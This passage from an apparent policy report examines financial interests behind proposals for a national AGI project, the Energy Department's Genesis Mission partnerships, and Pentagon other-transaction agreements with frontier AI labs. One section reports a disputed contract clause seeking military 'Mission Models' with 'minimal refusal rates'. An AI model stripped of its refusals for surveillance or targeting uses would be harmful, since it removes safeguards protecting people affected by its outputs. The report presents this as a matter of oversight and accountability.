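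An earlier commission, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, had a similar problem. Congress created it in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it until it closed in 2021. As chair he pushed for more defense spending to speed up the military's use of AI. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, critics objected that he was investing in AI startups at the same time through his venture capital firm, Innovation Endeavors. In October 2021 Schmidt started the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that makes recommendations on AI and national competitiveness. The commission's former executive director became its head, and Kuiken advises it. These ties connect a small group of people, but they are not evidence that Schmidt helped shape the AGI recommendation.

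### What the labs asked for themselves

The AI companies mostly wanted narrower help. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to extend a 35 percent tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centers, and to offer grants, loans or loan guarantees to the manufacturers that supply them. Days later its finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal "backstop" could help finance the company's chips, then retracted the word. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centers. In 2025 Anthropic urged the government to add 50 gigawatts of power for AI by 2027 and to open federal land to data centers.

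For a lab's shareholders, this sort of help is far more attractive than a merger under the Pentagon. A company with a guaranteed loan keeps its models, customers and profits, while taxpayers bear much of the loss if it fails. Officials could end up subsidizing the labs heavily without starting a national project or imposing the security rules or public control that are the best arguments for one.

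The political spending that the Bulletin counted among nine AI firms concerns Pentagon business more broadly, and nothing in the figures connects it to a campaign for an AGI project. In the last fiscal year, the Pentagon earmarked more than $5.8 billion for the firms' work, and they spent $7.7 million on defense lobbying, or about 13 cents for every $100 earmarked. Some of the growth in lobbying is unremarkable because several leading labs did not exist a decade ago. The rise in campaign giving is measured from 2022, a midterm year, to 2024, a presidential election year, when donors tend to give more.

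### What a financial stake proves

Aschenbrenner's financial stake does not refute his argument, because his shares have no bearing on whether Chinese spies can steal a lab's model weights. He also criticized OpenAI's security in an internal memo before he had a fund. He believes the memo was the real reason the company fired him, which OpenAI denies.

Aschenbrenner may also have believed his forecast before he invested on it. Sholto Douglas, a friend of his who works at Anthropic, told Goldman that Aschenbrenner was backing his stated views with his money. Anyone who expects AGI within a few years has a reason to buy shares in companies that would supply it, whether or not they want the government involved. Some people who accept his forecast still object to using it to raise money or to encouraging a race with China.

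Opponents of a national project have interests too. Many labs and investors oppose nationalization because they would lose control and future profits, and Harris and Harris designed their funding plan to keep investors' support. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Alexandr Wang wrote with Schmidt and Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argues against a Manhattan Project for AGI. It warns that China would notice such a project and might sabotage it before the United States could gain a decisive advantage. Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which sold data and testing services to AI labs and the Pentagon.

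Harris and Harris agree that the United States could not hide the project, but they draw the opposite conclusion, that it needs heavy security and operations to disrupt China's own efforts from the start. The two sides disagree about how China would react, and looking at anyone's investments cannot show which side is right.

Wang's position did suit his company in one respect, since a merger of the labs would have left Scale with fewer customers. He and his co-authors still wanted the government to support American chip factories and use more AI in the military. But a prediction of Schmidt's position based on his AI investments would probably have been wrong. Financial interests seem to be a poor guide to whether someone will support a national project, but a better guide to the terms they will accept.

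### Apollo and Operation Warp Speed

Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, instead recommend a public, civilian program closer to the Apollo moon program. They fear that a secret military project would destroy public trust and provoke China. They estimate that Apollo and the Manhattan Project each cost about 0.4 percent of GDP a year, a share equal to roughly $100 billion today.

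Their program would pay many more kinds of organization. It would fund AI education, safety research, and technical approaches that commercial labs neglect. Local advisers, modeled on the offices that help farmers adopt new methods, would help small businesses use AI. The government would also invest in shared data and new power plants. The leading labs would gain indirectly from cheaper electricity and more customers.

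Spreading the money makes it harder for one company to steer the program, but it also makes failure harder to notice. Apollo had a goal that anyone could check, while Chessen and Martell list seven objectives. Officials could claim some progress on each almost indefinitely. Naming the program after Apollo would not keep contractors out, because industry did most of Apollo's work. Martell is an executive at Cohesity, a data security and management company that could gain business from a national data infrastructure.

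Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 program to develop Covid-19 vaccines, is another model for paying companies. The government backed several at once and ordered doses before anyone knew which vaccines would work. Moderna received federal money for development as well as orders. Pfizer took no development money from the program but accepted a $1.95 billion order for 100 million doses, on the condition that regulators authorized the vaccine. The companies kept ownership of their vaccines and sold them around the world.

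This approach handled the problem of judgment well because independent regulators reviewed trials with tens of thousands of volunteers. In an AI version, the government could promise to buy a model if it passed agreed tests, such as finding flaws in military software. A test for AGI itself would be much harder to write, because people define AGI differently and a lab might train its model to pass. Only companies that can pay for their own development can wait for the government's payment, so most of the money would probably still go to the leading labs.

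| Plan | Who would be paid | How | Who would keep the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Labs, cloud companies, chip and power suppliers | Defense contracts or a joint venture | Government keeps military uses; companies sell civilian ones |
| The commission | Leading AI, cloud and data center companies | Multiyear contracts and priority for supplies | Not specified |
| Harris and Harris | The labs' investors, plus security and oversight bodies | Shares of sales, possible tax breaks, federal money for security | Investors profit from models that are safe to sell |
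| Chessen and Martell | Schools, researchers, advisers to businesses, builders of data and power infrastructure | Federal funding | Wide public use |
| Warp Speed approach | Several competing developers | Orders that depend on results, some development money | Developers keep the technology; government gets what it ordered |

### Which clauses would remain?

Readers who cannot judge a proposal's technical claims can still ask which parts its author would keep if they had nothing to gain.

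A commission with no financial stake that feared losing a race with China might still ask for a large program and the authority to run it. But it would have little reason to promise money to "leading" companies without competition, and it would probably specify who would own the model weights. What a proposal omits can therefore be as much evidence of its author's interests as what it includes.

An author with no shares at stake would keep Aschenbrenner's demands for better security and his suggestion that the Senate confirm the project's key officials. They might also let the companies sell civilian versions in some form, since the public would benefit, but would probably add that the companies should first repay some of the public money.

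A neutral author could have proposed much of the plan by Harris and Harris, including direct access to researchers and federal money for security. The same is not true of dividing revenue by market value, a risk Harris and Harris had already identified. Paying investors something is harder to dismiss because the government does not own the technology it would need. A neutral author would still have to decide how much to pay them, and would want someone other than the labs to calculate it.

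The same test applies to people who oppose a national project. Wang would have had a reason to resist a merger whatever China did, but the warning about sabotage does not depend on his company's sales.

The test has limits, because authors without investments may still want influence, jobs or grants, and a clause that enriches its author can be correct. The DX rating would benefit the labs that received it, but it might also be the only way to build the data centers in time. When a clause fails the test, the reader should look for evidence from people who would not profit from it. For the DX rating, those are the utilities and rival chip buyers whose orders would be filled later.

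## The Genesis Mission: AI companies inside the national laboratories

The Energy Department already works with many of the companies that a national AGI project would need. Its Genesis Mission, which aims to speed up science with AI, has no instruction to build AGI, but it is the closest thing the United States has to a civilian, government-run AI program. In the older cases the government paid its contractors, but in this one Nvidia, OpenAI and others have promised the government computing and models worth billions of dollars. Excess profit is therefore a smaller worry than the influence and dependence that gifts can bring.

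### The November 2025 order

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), called for a national effort comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. It also created the American Science and Security Platform, which is supposed to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers with commercial cloud computing, scientific AI models, federal datasets and robotic laboratories. Researchers would use it to train models and build AI agents that test hypotheses and run experiments.

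Public officials direct the mission. Energy Secretary Chris Wright is responsible for carrying it out, and Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, leads it as director. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, provides general leadership and coordinates the other agencies. Wright's main deadlines, counted from the date of the order, were:

- 60 days to propose at least 20 national challenges in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors
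- 90 days to identify available computing, including what industry partners could supply
- 120 days to choose the first data and models, and to plan how to add datasets from other agencies, universities and approved companies
- 240 days to review the laboratories' capacity for experiments directed by AI
- 270 days, or until August 21, 2026, to try to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge

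The order sets a deadline for showing that the platform works, but none for its clauses on partnerships with companies. Those clauses require Wright to write standard agreements and clear policies on who owns, licenses and sells inventions, including those from AI-directed experiments. He also has to set "uniform and stringent" rules on access to data, and procedures for vetting outsiders who use the platform. The order creates no enforceable rights, so nobody can sue over the result.

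### Twenty-four memoranda

On December 18, 2025, the Department of Energy announced memoranda of understanding with 24 organizations (*Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*, 2025). They included four frontier labs (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI), the cloud companies Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and CoreWeave, and the chip companies Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Cerebras and Groq. Palantir and a few small research companies also signed.

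A memorandum of understanding usually records what two parties intend to do together. Unlike a contract, it typically creates no duties that a court can enforce and sets no price, delivery date or remedy if one side fails, so a company that lost interest could stop. The department did not publish the terms of the memorandums with its announcement. The texts probably differ, since the chief executive of one signatory, Radical AI, told FedScoop that his company "went back and forth" with the department to customize its version (*Energy Department unveils 24 AI research partners in Genesis Mission push*).

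The department chose the 24 without a competition. They had either answered a request for information, which agencies use to gauge interest before committing to anything, or already had projects with the department. That seems acceptable for a document that awards no money, though it gave the companies an early place in the program.

The public offers were fairly general. OpenAI's staff already worked across the national laboratories to bring its models into research, and the company wanted more scientists to use the models alongside their existing tools. Amazon Web Services was developing AI tools with Idaho National Laboratory to cut costs and development time. Radical AI offered its experience with a laboratory where AI and robots run experiments and feed the results into the next round. The department also promised that any products made for the mission would be "architecture-agnostic",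 which presumably means they should run on more than one company's hardware.

### The consortium and the promised billions

In February 2026 the department set up the Genesis Mission Consortium to organize the partners. RTI International, a nonprofit research institute, administers it through a hub called TechWerx. The consortium has working groups on AI models and their validation, data standards, computing infrastructure, and robotics. By July its members were all 17 of the department's national laboratories, five nuclear weapons plants and sites, and 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies.

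Companies could plausibly use the working groups to influence the program's goals. A company that sells models has an interest in how the government validates them, and a cloud company has an interest in which data formats become standard. But these companies also know the subject, and a standard written without them might not work. Independent administration helps, but RTI's job is to arrange partnerships, not to judge whether the government needs them.

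At a summit on July 22, 2026, the department announced more than $800 million in commitments from consortium members. According to the Department of Energy (2026), the commitments were computing credits, access to AI models, cloud infrastructure, scientific expertise, research partnerships and some direct funding. Most of these are in kind. The department did not break the total down by company or say how much was cash.

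The October total was three times as large, at $2.4 billion from 11 partners. It is unclear whether this includes the July commitments. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis* (Wilkinson, 2026) gives the three largest sums, and *英伟达、AMD、OpenAI等巨头承诺24亿美元，特朗普政府借AI推动联邦科研*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), gives the next two.

| Partner | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | $1 billion |
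| AMD | $500 million |
| OpenAI | $200 million |
| Anthropic | $150 million |
| Google | $150 million |
| Six others | about $400 million together |

Nvidia itself set the value of its $1 billion commitment and will spread the money over five years, according to *Nvidia commits $1 billion to US science over five years* (Constantin, 2026). It will support university research, American quantum computing, and cloud providers that serve the government, but Nvidia has not disclosed the split. Cloud providers are among the main buyers of Nvidia's chips, so part of the gift may come back to the company as sales.

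Credits are also hard to value. Suppose a company sells an hour of computing for $10 and spends $4 to supply it. If its machines would otherwise stand idle, $150 million in credits, enough for 15 million hours, would cost it $60 million. If paying customers are waiting, each donated hour costs it a $10 sale, so the same credits would cost it the full $150 million. Cloud capacity was scarce in October 2026, which made the donations more generous but also gave the companies a reason to serve paying customers first. 凤凰网 noted that it was unclear how the companies would reserve the promised computing for researchers.

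Even at face value, the partners' gifts are worth less than the public funding. In July the White House announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments from over 15 agencies (*Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). The partners therefore can't dictate the program by threatening to withdraw their donations.

No one has published what the donors get in return. One likely benefit is a place on the teams that receive federal grants. In the mission's $293 million funding round, large teams had to include a private partner, and Wilkinson reported that companies outnumbered universities, national laboratories and nonprofits among the participants in the first 278 awards. The grants were competitive, with more than 5,000 proposals by Nvidia's count, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects* (2026).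 Universities and national laboratories lead most of the 12 later, larger awards, totaling $159 million, that the Department of Energy described in October. But a scientist who wanted a large first-round grant had to find a company partner before applying, which gives companies some say over which ideas get proposed.

### A leased supercomputer at Oak Ridge

Wright cites the machines as an example of how the mission speeds up government. At a conference in May 2026, he said that officials skip the long process and just say, "let's make a business deal that works for industry and government". He also said the government would not design or build the biggest new machines. GovCIO Media's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government-Industry Partnership Model* (2026) reports his remarks and describes one such deal.

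A contractor runs Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee for the department, as at the weapons laboratories. Oak Ridge joined with AMD to build two supercomputers, Lux and Discovery. Gina Tourassi, who leads computing at the laboratory, called Lux "a true co-investment model". Oak Ridge leases Lux, operates it, and provides the data, space, power and cooling. In May, Tourassi expected Lux to be running by July.

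- **Ownership:** Oak Ridge did not buy Lux, so the owner is presumably AMD or a partner that finances it.
- **Computing time:** Tourassi did not say whether AMD can use part of the machine. If it can, the government's electricity and floor space partly support the company's own work.
- **Results:** She did not discuss who keeps them. The answer probably depends on who runs the experiment and under which agreement.
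- **Competition:** Wright's description suggests that there was no ordinary bidding, but neither he nor Tourassi said whether other chip companies had a chance to make an offer.

A lease weakens one protection of the GOCO model. When the government replaced the operator of Los Alamos, it kept the equipment, but the government would have to return Lux or renegotiate when the lease ends. Because AI chips age quickly, leasing does keep the laboratory from owning an outdated machine in five years. Whether the deal was good for taxpayers depends on the rent and the length of the lease, which GovCIO Media did not report.

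Both AMD and Nvidia supply the laboratories. Nvidia is helping Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois build Solstice and Equinox, two of the seven new systems it supports at Argonne and Los Alamos. One of the two will be the department's largest supercomputer for science. Because rival chip companies supply different laboratories, the department can compare their prices and performance. NASA could no longer do this easily once SpaceX was the only American company flying crews.

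### Who owns a model built with a company

The Department of Energy has published more about projects with federal funding. Its *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026) contains model terms for the teams that win awards. Other transactions are the same kind of flexible agreement that the Army first used with Boeing. Teams can negotiate some of the model terms. The terms do not cover the memoranda or the donated credits.

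An award winner may keep the patents on its inventions, and the government receives a permanent free license to use them. This clause closely follows the standard one for federally funded research, so it does not specially favor AI companies, although DuPont gave up its patents in the Manhattan Project. A company that works with a laboratory also gets an option to negotiate an exclusive license, in an agreed field, to inventions that the laboratory's own staff make.

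Each side owns the AI models, code and data it develops alone, and the two share what they develop together. Ownership is harder to settle for a fine-tuned model, which is an existing general model that a team trains further on specialized data. If a national laboratory adapted an AI company's frontier model to fusion research, one of three options in the sample would let the laboratory own the adjusted weights but use them only as the original model's license allowed. Rights to use the original model end with the project unless the two sides sign a separate license, so the government could own an improvement that it cannot run.

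The department anticipated part of this problem. Whoever delivers a model must certify that they hold enough rights to every component for the model to run on the American Science Cloud, the department's shared research system. This is a good protection if officials insist that the rights last beyond the project. Otherwise, like the F-35 program, the laboratory would have to buy access after losing its bargaining power.

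The team also has to choose who may release the finished model. If it chooses the company, the company can distribute the model within the United States at once, while the department must wait two years before sharing the nonpublic parts outside the government and its contractors. If it chooses the laboratory's operator, the company keeps a copy for its own use. In either case, whoever creates data or a model can mark it as protected for five years. An alternative version of the agreement avoids most of these questions by requiring both sides to release everything they make, including the model weights, under an open-source license.

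Other terms limit the department's exposure. It can pay as milestones are completed, review a project after six months and stop it. GAO and the department's inspector general can examine records related to the work. But a team may black out "business sensitive" parts of the agreement among its members, so even the department may not see every term between a company and a university.

Under their agreement, the laboratory and the company exchange no money. Each pays for its own contribution, and either can leave with 30 days' notice. The laboratory can therefore easily drop a poor partner, but the company can just as easily pull out of a project that depends on its model.

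### Fast deals and dependence on the donors

The strongest argument for Wright's approach is that computing hardware goes out of date faster than the government usually buys it. If officials spent three years writing requirements and comparing bids, the laboratory would receive chips a generation or two old. Meanwhile, scientists would use whatever they could get or leave for companies with better machines. Gifts also make failed experiments cheaper, since a laboratory can try several companies' models before paying for any.

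Free trials can create vendor lock-in. Suppose a laboratory receives $10 million a year in credits for three years and builds its software around the donor's system, so that moving to a rival would cost $6 million. When the credits run out, the donor can charge up to $6 million more than the rival over the next contract before switching would save the laboratory money. A promise of architecture-agnostic products would reduce that sum if the department enforced it, because software that runs on several systems is cheaper to move.

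The laboratories are better placed to resist this than the Army was with Boeing. They have run supercomputers for decades and employ people who can test a supplier's claims. The Office of Science has also managed contractors better than the department's nuclear weapons side has. The laboratories seem more likely to become dependent on suppliers for models than for machines, since the frontier AI companies understand their own models much better than any customer can.

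Federal agencies also have to find staff and electricity to use the donations. Some scientists worry that the department is moving money from other research to pay for Genesis. In a November 2026 interview with Zhang, Gil rejected reports that his office was doing so.

Access to government data may be worth more to the companies than any fee. The administration calls federal scientific data a "national strategic asset" (Hendrix, 2025, *Trump Executive Order Launches AI ‘Genesis Mission’*). The White House's plans include training models on veterans' health records and genetic data, analyzing more than 150 petabytes of NASA's space data, and using decades of nuclear weapons data to test materials. AI companies have already trained on much of the public internet, so nonpublic scientific records of this quality could give a company an advantage that its rivals cannot buy. The White House did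 not say which companies, if any, would see the veterans' or weapons data.

Under the sample terms, outside cloud and AI services must not keep a project's data or train on it. Nobody may share personal, classified or other restricted data without written permission, and laboratories control access to their own computers. For two years after a project, the award winner needs the department's approval to give nonpublic data to foreign-controlled companies.

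Project partners may use the data and models that the project creates for "internal, non-commercial R&D". That limit works reasonably well for a drug company, which has to take a separate product through trials before selling it. It would be hard to enforce at a frontier AI company, where the same researchers may also work on the next commercial model. A stricter rule would confine the data to computers that the national laboratory controls and require the company's copies to be deleted when the project ends, but some companies might then decline to take part.

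Much of the evidence needed to judge these deals is still not public: the terms of the memoranda, the value of each company's gift in cash and in kind, and any promises the government made in return. Wright's first annual report on the mission was due by November 24, 2026, and must cover the scope and results of the public-private partnerships. The order requires him to send the report to the president but does not require anyone to publish it.

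## The Pentagon's agreements with frontier AI labs since 2025

The Pentagon pays some of the companies that donate to the Genesis Mission. It pays them largely through other transactions (OTs), the loose kind of agreement that the Army stopped using for Future Combat Systems after members of Congress objected. Twenty years later, that objection has much less influence. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made OTs the default for the Pentagon's software programs, and in April Trump ordered the department to prefer them more generally.

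### How an other transaction works

The law does not treat an other transaction (OT) as a procurement contract, so the Federal Acquisition Regulation doesn't apply. Neither does the Competition in Contracting Act, which generally requires open competition, or the Contract Disputes Act, which governs how agencies and contractors settle claims. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) traces the Pentagon's authority to 1989, when Congress let its research agency use OTs for research. Congress later extended the authority to the whole department, then to prototypes and production.

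A company with a commercial technology might go through these steps:

1. Officials describe a problem and invite companies to pitch solutions in short papers, slides or demonstrations. They can choose several companies and don't need a formal set of criteria fixed in advance.
2. Officials check that the law allows a prototype agreement. The easiest way to qualify is to include a "nontraditional" defense contractor, roughly a company that has not done much business under the Pentagon's standard rules. Frontier labs fit easily.
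3. The two sides negotiate the terms from a blank page, including payment, audits, patents and data rights.
4. If the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can give the company production work without a new competition, provided that the first award was competitive and the agreement allowed for it. The pitches in the first step count as competition.

Suppose five companies pitch for a $2 million prototype and one wins. Two years later the Pentagon gives the winner a $500 million production deal without letting the other four bid, although a rival might have caught up by then. A company that expects this has a reason to build the prototype at a loss.

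The Pentagon also learns less about prices under an OT. Under an ordinary contract for a new system, officials can usually demand the company's cost data, while under an OT they get only what they negotiate. GAO reviewed 18 weapons programs that used OTs for prototypes and found that ten had switched or planned to switch to standard contracts for production, which officials said gave them more insight into costs and reduced the risk of overpaying. Using an OT makes less difference for an off-the-shelf AI model, because an ordinary contract for a commercial product often requires no cost data either, and officials can see what other customers pay. They can't make that comparison for a model that a lab adapts for the military, because it has no market price.

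A company that loses an ordinary contract can file a protest, which often holds up the award during a review. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that it is unclear how far a company can contest an OT award in court. Although protests are slow and companies sometimes file them to delay a rival, SpaceX got into military launch by suing the Air Force, and Palantir sued the government in 2016 to win a contract with the Army. Palantir's technology chief later told senators that the Pentagon should become more comfortable with OTs, which would make such challenges harder for newcomers.

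Little information about these agreements is public. The Pentagon sends Congress a yearly list of other transaction agreements (OTs) but does not publish it. The journalist Jack Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, reports that OTs are also missing from USAspending, the government's main public spending site. In February 2026, the government began moving the procurement database that lists them to a site that requires a login.

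### Fast growth and missing records

The Pentagon made about 1,700 other transaction (OT) awards in 2019 and 7,400 in 2024. The total value of its OT awards rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to $18 billion in 2024.

The Pentagon's inspector general found in 2021 and 2022 that the department did not know how many other transaction agreements (OTs) it had, what they were worth or which prototypes had moved into production. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found similar problems in September 2025. The Pentagon had told Congress that OT prototypes led to 48 standard production contracts in fiscal 2023, but only seven of the 48 were standard production contracts, and most of the rest were OTs. Officials blamed a field they had left out of a data request and agreed to GAO's recommendations.

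Some records also name the wrong company. Half of the prototype money from 2021 to 2024 went through consortia, groups of companies that a management organization runs for the government. In 395 of 2,431 consortium records that GAO checked, the Pentagon listed the management organization instead of the company doing the work. With records like these, the department would struggle to notice that it was favoring a supplier, even if it was looking.

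### Four awards of up to $200 million

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, "each with a $200M ceiling" (CDAO, 2025). OpenAI had received its award a month earlier. All four agreed to build prototypes of frontier AI for warfighting and office work.

An agreement's ceiling is the most the Pentagon can spend under it without changing its terms. The government owes the company only what it has obligated, meaning legally committed, which can be a small fraction of the ceiling.

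| Agreement | Ceiling | Obligated |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's augmented-reality headset for the Army | $21.9 billion | about $1.4 billion by April 2025 |
| OpenAI's prototype | $200 million | $1,999,999 by March 2026 |
| Anthropic's, Google's and xAI's prototypes, each | $200 million | $1,999,998 at signing |

The figures for the last three labs come from the Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), which lists xAI's award under the name AIQ Phase. Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) predicted that OpenAI's deal would not have the Pentagon's usual inflated headline number, because the work was due to finish in about a year. But according to HigherGov, a procurement database, the Pentagon had obligated one more dollar by the end of March 2026 and had extended the agreement to June 2027. OpenAI had earned more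 from a $3.5 million agreement to train US Cyber Command staff, which Poulson noticed months after the better-known award.

These figures may not include money the Pentagon has since committed for classified work. The ceiling also matters in itself, because officials can increase spending a hundredfold without choosing a supplier again.

### What the labs agreed to supply

More is known about the agreements because the news site The Intercept sued for the records. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, describes more than 400 pages of these records, many of them heavily redacted. All four agreements provide for the lab and the military to share information with each other. A researcher Biddle interviewed was struck by how closely the labs' engineers were to work with the Pentagon on surveillance and targeting.

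The labs also agreed to forecast the risks of AI, including the risks of models they might build next. The AI Now Institute reproduces a passage in which the Pentagon explains that frontier labs have a clear view of coming developments and can help it "avoid strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief scientist and a former OpenAI safety engineer, sees a conflict of interest in letting companies report on the risks of their own products. Officials have good reason to ask the labs, because nobody outside a lab knows as much about its next model. But a lab that helps the Pentagon decide which risks to worry about could steer it away from risks that would hurt the lab's sales, even if nobody intended it.

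The records also include a dispute over what OpenAI promised. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports on an expanded version of the agreement, under which OpenAI would test and refine "Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates". Commercial models refuse some requests for safety reasons, and the Pentagon apparently wanted one that rarely refused. OpenAI appears to accept the expanded version in a separate document that both sides signed on February 6, 2026.

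OpenAI says that the clause was in an early draft, that it rejected the wording and that the Pentagon removed it. The government's lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and days later said it was not the final version. The Pentagon now says that no active OpenAI contract contains the phrase. In the version that OpenAI signed on February 27, the section on Mission Models has the same heading, but the government has blacked out all of the text beneath it. (The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright in a separate case, though its account here relies on documents that the government released.)

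OpenAI may well be right about the clause. The episode is still worrying, because if the government's own lawyer could not say which text was the contract, Congress and the public have little hope of checking whether either side is keeping to it. In the same episode, the Pentagon pushed a lab for looser terms, which is closer to the danger of a state commandeering its suppliers than to contractor capture.

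Terms of use have loosened. In June 2025 an OpenAI official told Breaking Defense that every use would have to follow company policies, which prohibited using its models to develop or use weapons. OpenAI says it secured limits on autonomous killing and on spying on Americans in its February 2026 agreement, but The Intercept reads the drafting as allowing any use the government considers legal. Anthropic lost its Pentagon business over the same question. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar quoted in George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), says contracts like these increasingly set the rules for military AI in place of laws or regulations, and doubts they are well suited to it.

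The parties to an OT also negotiate the rights in models and data. In August 2025 the Pentagon issued guidance on securing the rights it needs to use, maintain, repair and upgrade AI systems throughout their lives, according to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026). The guidance is sensible given the Pentagon's experience with the F-35, but it came a month after the four awards, so the Pentagon would have had to win any extra rights from companies it had already chosen. It had an opportunity to do so when it expanded the agreements in 2026.

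### Eight companies on classified networks

Anthropic was the first frontier lab to work on the Pentagon's classified networks. In February 2026 the Pentagon reached deals with xAI and OpenAI to use their models on those networks. On May 1 it announced agreements with eight companies: SpaceX (which by then owned xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and the startup Reflection.

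The Pentagon said having so many suppliers would prevent "vendor lock". It had opened GenAI.mil, the portal that offers commercial models to its staff, in December 2025 (DefenseScoop (2026)). Within five months more than 1.3 million people had used it, entering tens of millions of prompts.

Those numbers show that people use the tools but don't establish whether the tools work. In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked how the Pentagon compares the accuracy of different companies' models, and what limits the eight companies had agreed to. She wrote that the department had told Congress almost nothing about the agreements except that they allow "lawful operational use". She also asked why the department had chosen Reflection, which had not yet released a model to the public. The president's son is a partner at a firm that invests in Reflection.

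The Pentagon may have had a good reason to choose Reflection. The company has said that it wants to build models whose weights anyone can download, and the Pentagon could run such a model on its own machines without depending on the company. But officials have not published their reasons. The year before, DefenseScoop asked the Pentagon's AI office whether and how it had vetted the first four labs' models, and the office responded in general terms.

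The classified deals also make it harder to tell a prototype from a finished product. With a missile, officials can judge a prototype before they order a thousand. The Pentagon put OpenAI's models on classified networks by expanding the prototype agreement, and a month later the procurement record still listed the agreement as a prototype. If the military can use a prototype widely, officials may never reach the point at which the weapons programs switched to standard contracts and officials asked about costs.

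### Palantir's Maven becomes permanent

The Pentagon's largest commitment to military AI software is to Palantir, which doesn't train frontier models. Palantir runs the Maven Smart System, which grew out of a 2017 project to use AI to find objects in drone footage. Google left the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over as the main partner.

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes software that puts drone video, satellite images, radar and other data on one map. A user can select a target there, compare the available weapons and order a strike. The US command for the Middle East connected 179 data sources to it in 2024. In Army exercises, a targeting team of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a team of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The United States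 used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran.

Palantir's position owes a lot to Maven, a product that officers want. The Pentagon signed the five-year Maven contract in May 2024 and raised its limit to nearly $1.3 billion a year later. On March 9, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). That gives it its own line in the defense budget and a place in the department's five-year spending plan. For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon requested a combined $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle management system.

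A program of record can still lose its funding, because Congress votes on it every year. Future Combat Systems ended despite having far more money. A separate budget line also helps oversight, since members of Congress can see it and cut it. Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer at Georgetown University, told DefenseScoop that making Maven a program of record pushes the military services to organize training and maintenance. But she also thinks Maven succeeded because it had so little structure, and doubts the change was necessary.

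The Pentagon could in principle keep Maven and replace Palantir, but another company would have to reconnect all of Maven's data sources and retrain its users, whom CSIS estimates to number about 80,000. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that if Maven became the military's main command platform, it would lock the Pentagon in "for a decade".

Competition among the labs does little to reduce the Pentagon's dependence on Palantir. Until 2026 Anthropic's Claude was the only frontier model inside Maven. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, complained that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and promised that it would not be again. Palantir says that its software works with many companies' models. If so, the Pentagon can change the model inside Maven fairly easily, but only through Palantir, and it has no comparable second supplier for the software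 around the model. A lab that wants its model in Maven also needs Palantir's cooperation. As the integrator, Palantir may end up with more power over the Pentagon than the labs that make the models, much as Boeing did as the Army's integrator.

### Did faster buying widen the field?

OTs arguably brought in new suppliers. Companies had long told GAO that the cost and complexity of government rules kept them away. None of the four labs is among the five big defense contractors. The Pentagon also went from one frontier lab on its classified networks to several within months, which let it replace Claude. Space Force officials told GAO that an OT had cut two to three months from a selection they expected to take five.

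Four traditional contractors (Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, L3Harris and Raytheon) directly received $8.2 billion of the $62.9 billion that the Pentagon committed through other transaction agreements (OTs) from 2021 to 2024, and may have received more through consortia. About 94 percent of the money went to agreements in which a nontraditional contractor had a significant part, but the Pentagon doesn't know how much those contractors themselves received. Microsoft and the drugmaker AstraZeneca also count as nontraditional contractors, though both already had many customers. The military sometimes limits competition too, as in July 2025, when the Army combined 75 contracts into a single agreement with Palantir (U.S. Army (2025)).

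The Pentagon earmarked $5.8 billion in a year for the nine AI firms in the Bulletin's analysis, but that total covers all of their defense work. The four prototype agreements account for only about $8 million of known commitments. Even the $5.8 billion is a small part of a Pentagon budget of nearly $1 trillion.

Frank Kendall, who oversaw weapons buying in the Obama administration, encouraged the use of OTs in some cases. But he told the Bulletin that they are the perfect way to arrange a sweetheart deal, and that a poorly written one makes it very hard to hold a contractor accountable. The released records contain no evidence that the Pentagon favored one of these companies. If it had, a losing bidder might have no way to protest, auditors might have no cost data, and the public might not be able to find the agreement.

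The Pentagon could restore some of these checks without losing much speed. After signing each agreement, it could publish the terms, with the secret parts removed, and explain why it chose the winner. It could also require a standard contract or a new competition once spending on an AI prototype passes a set amount. Neither step would delay the first award, when newcomers benefit most from a fast process.

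### How little the labs need the money

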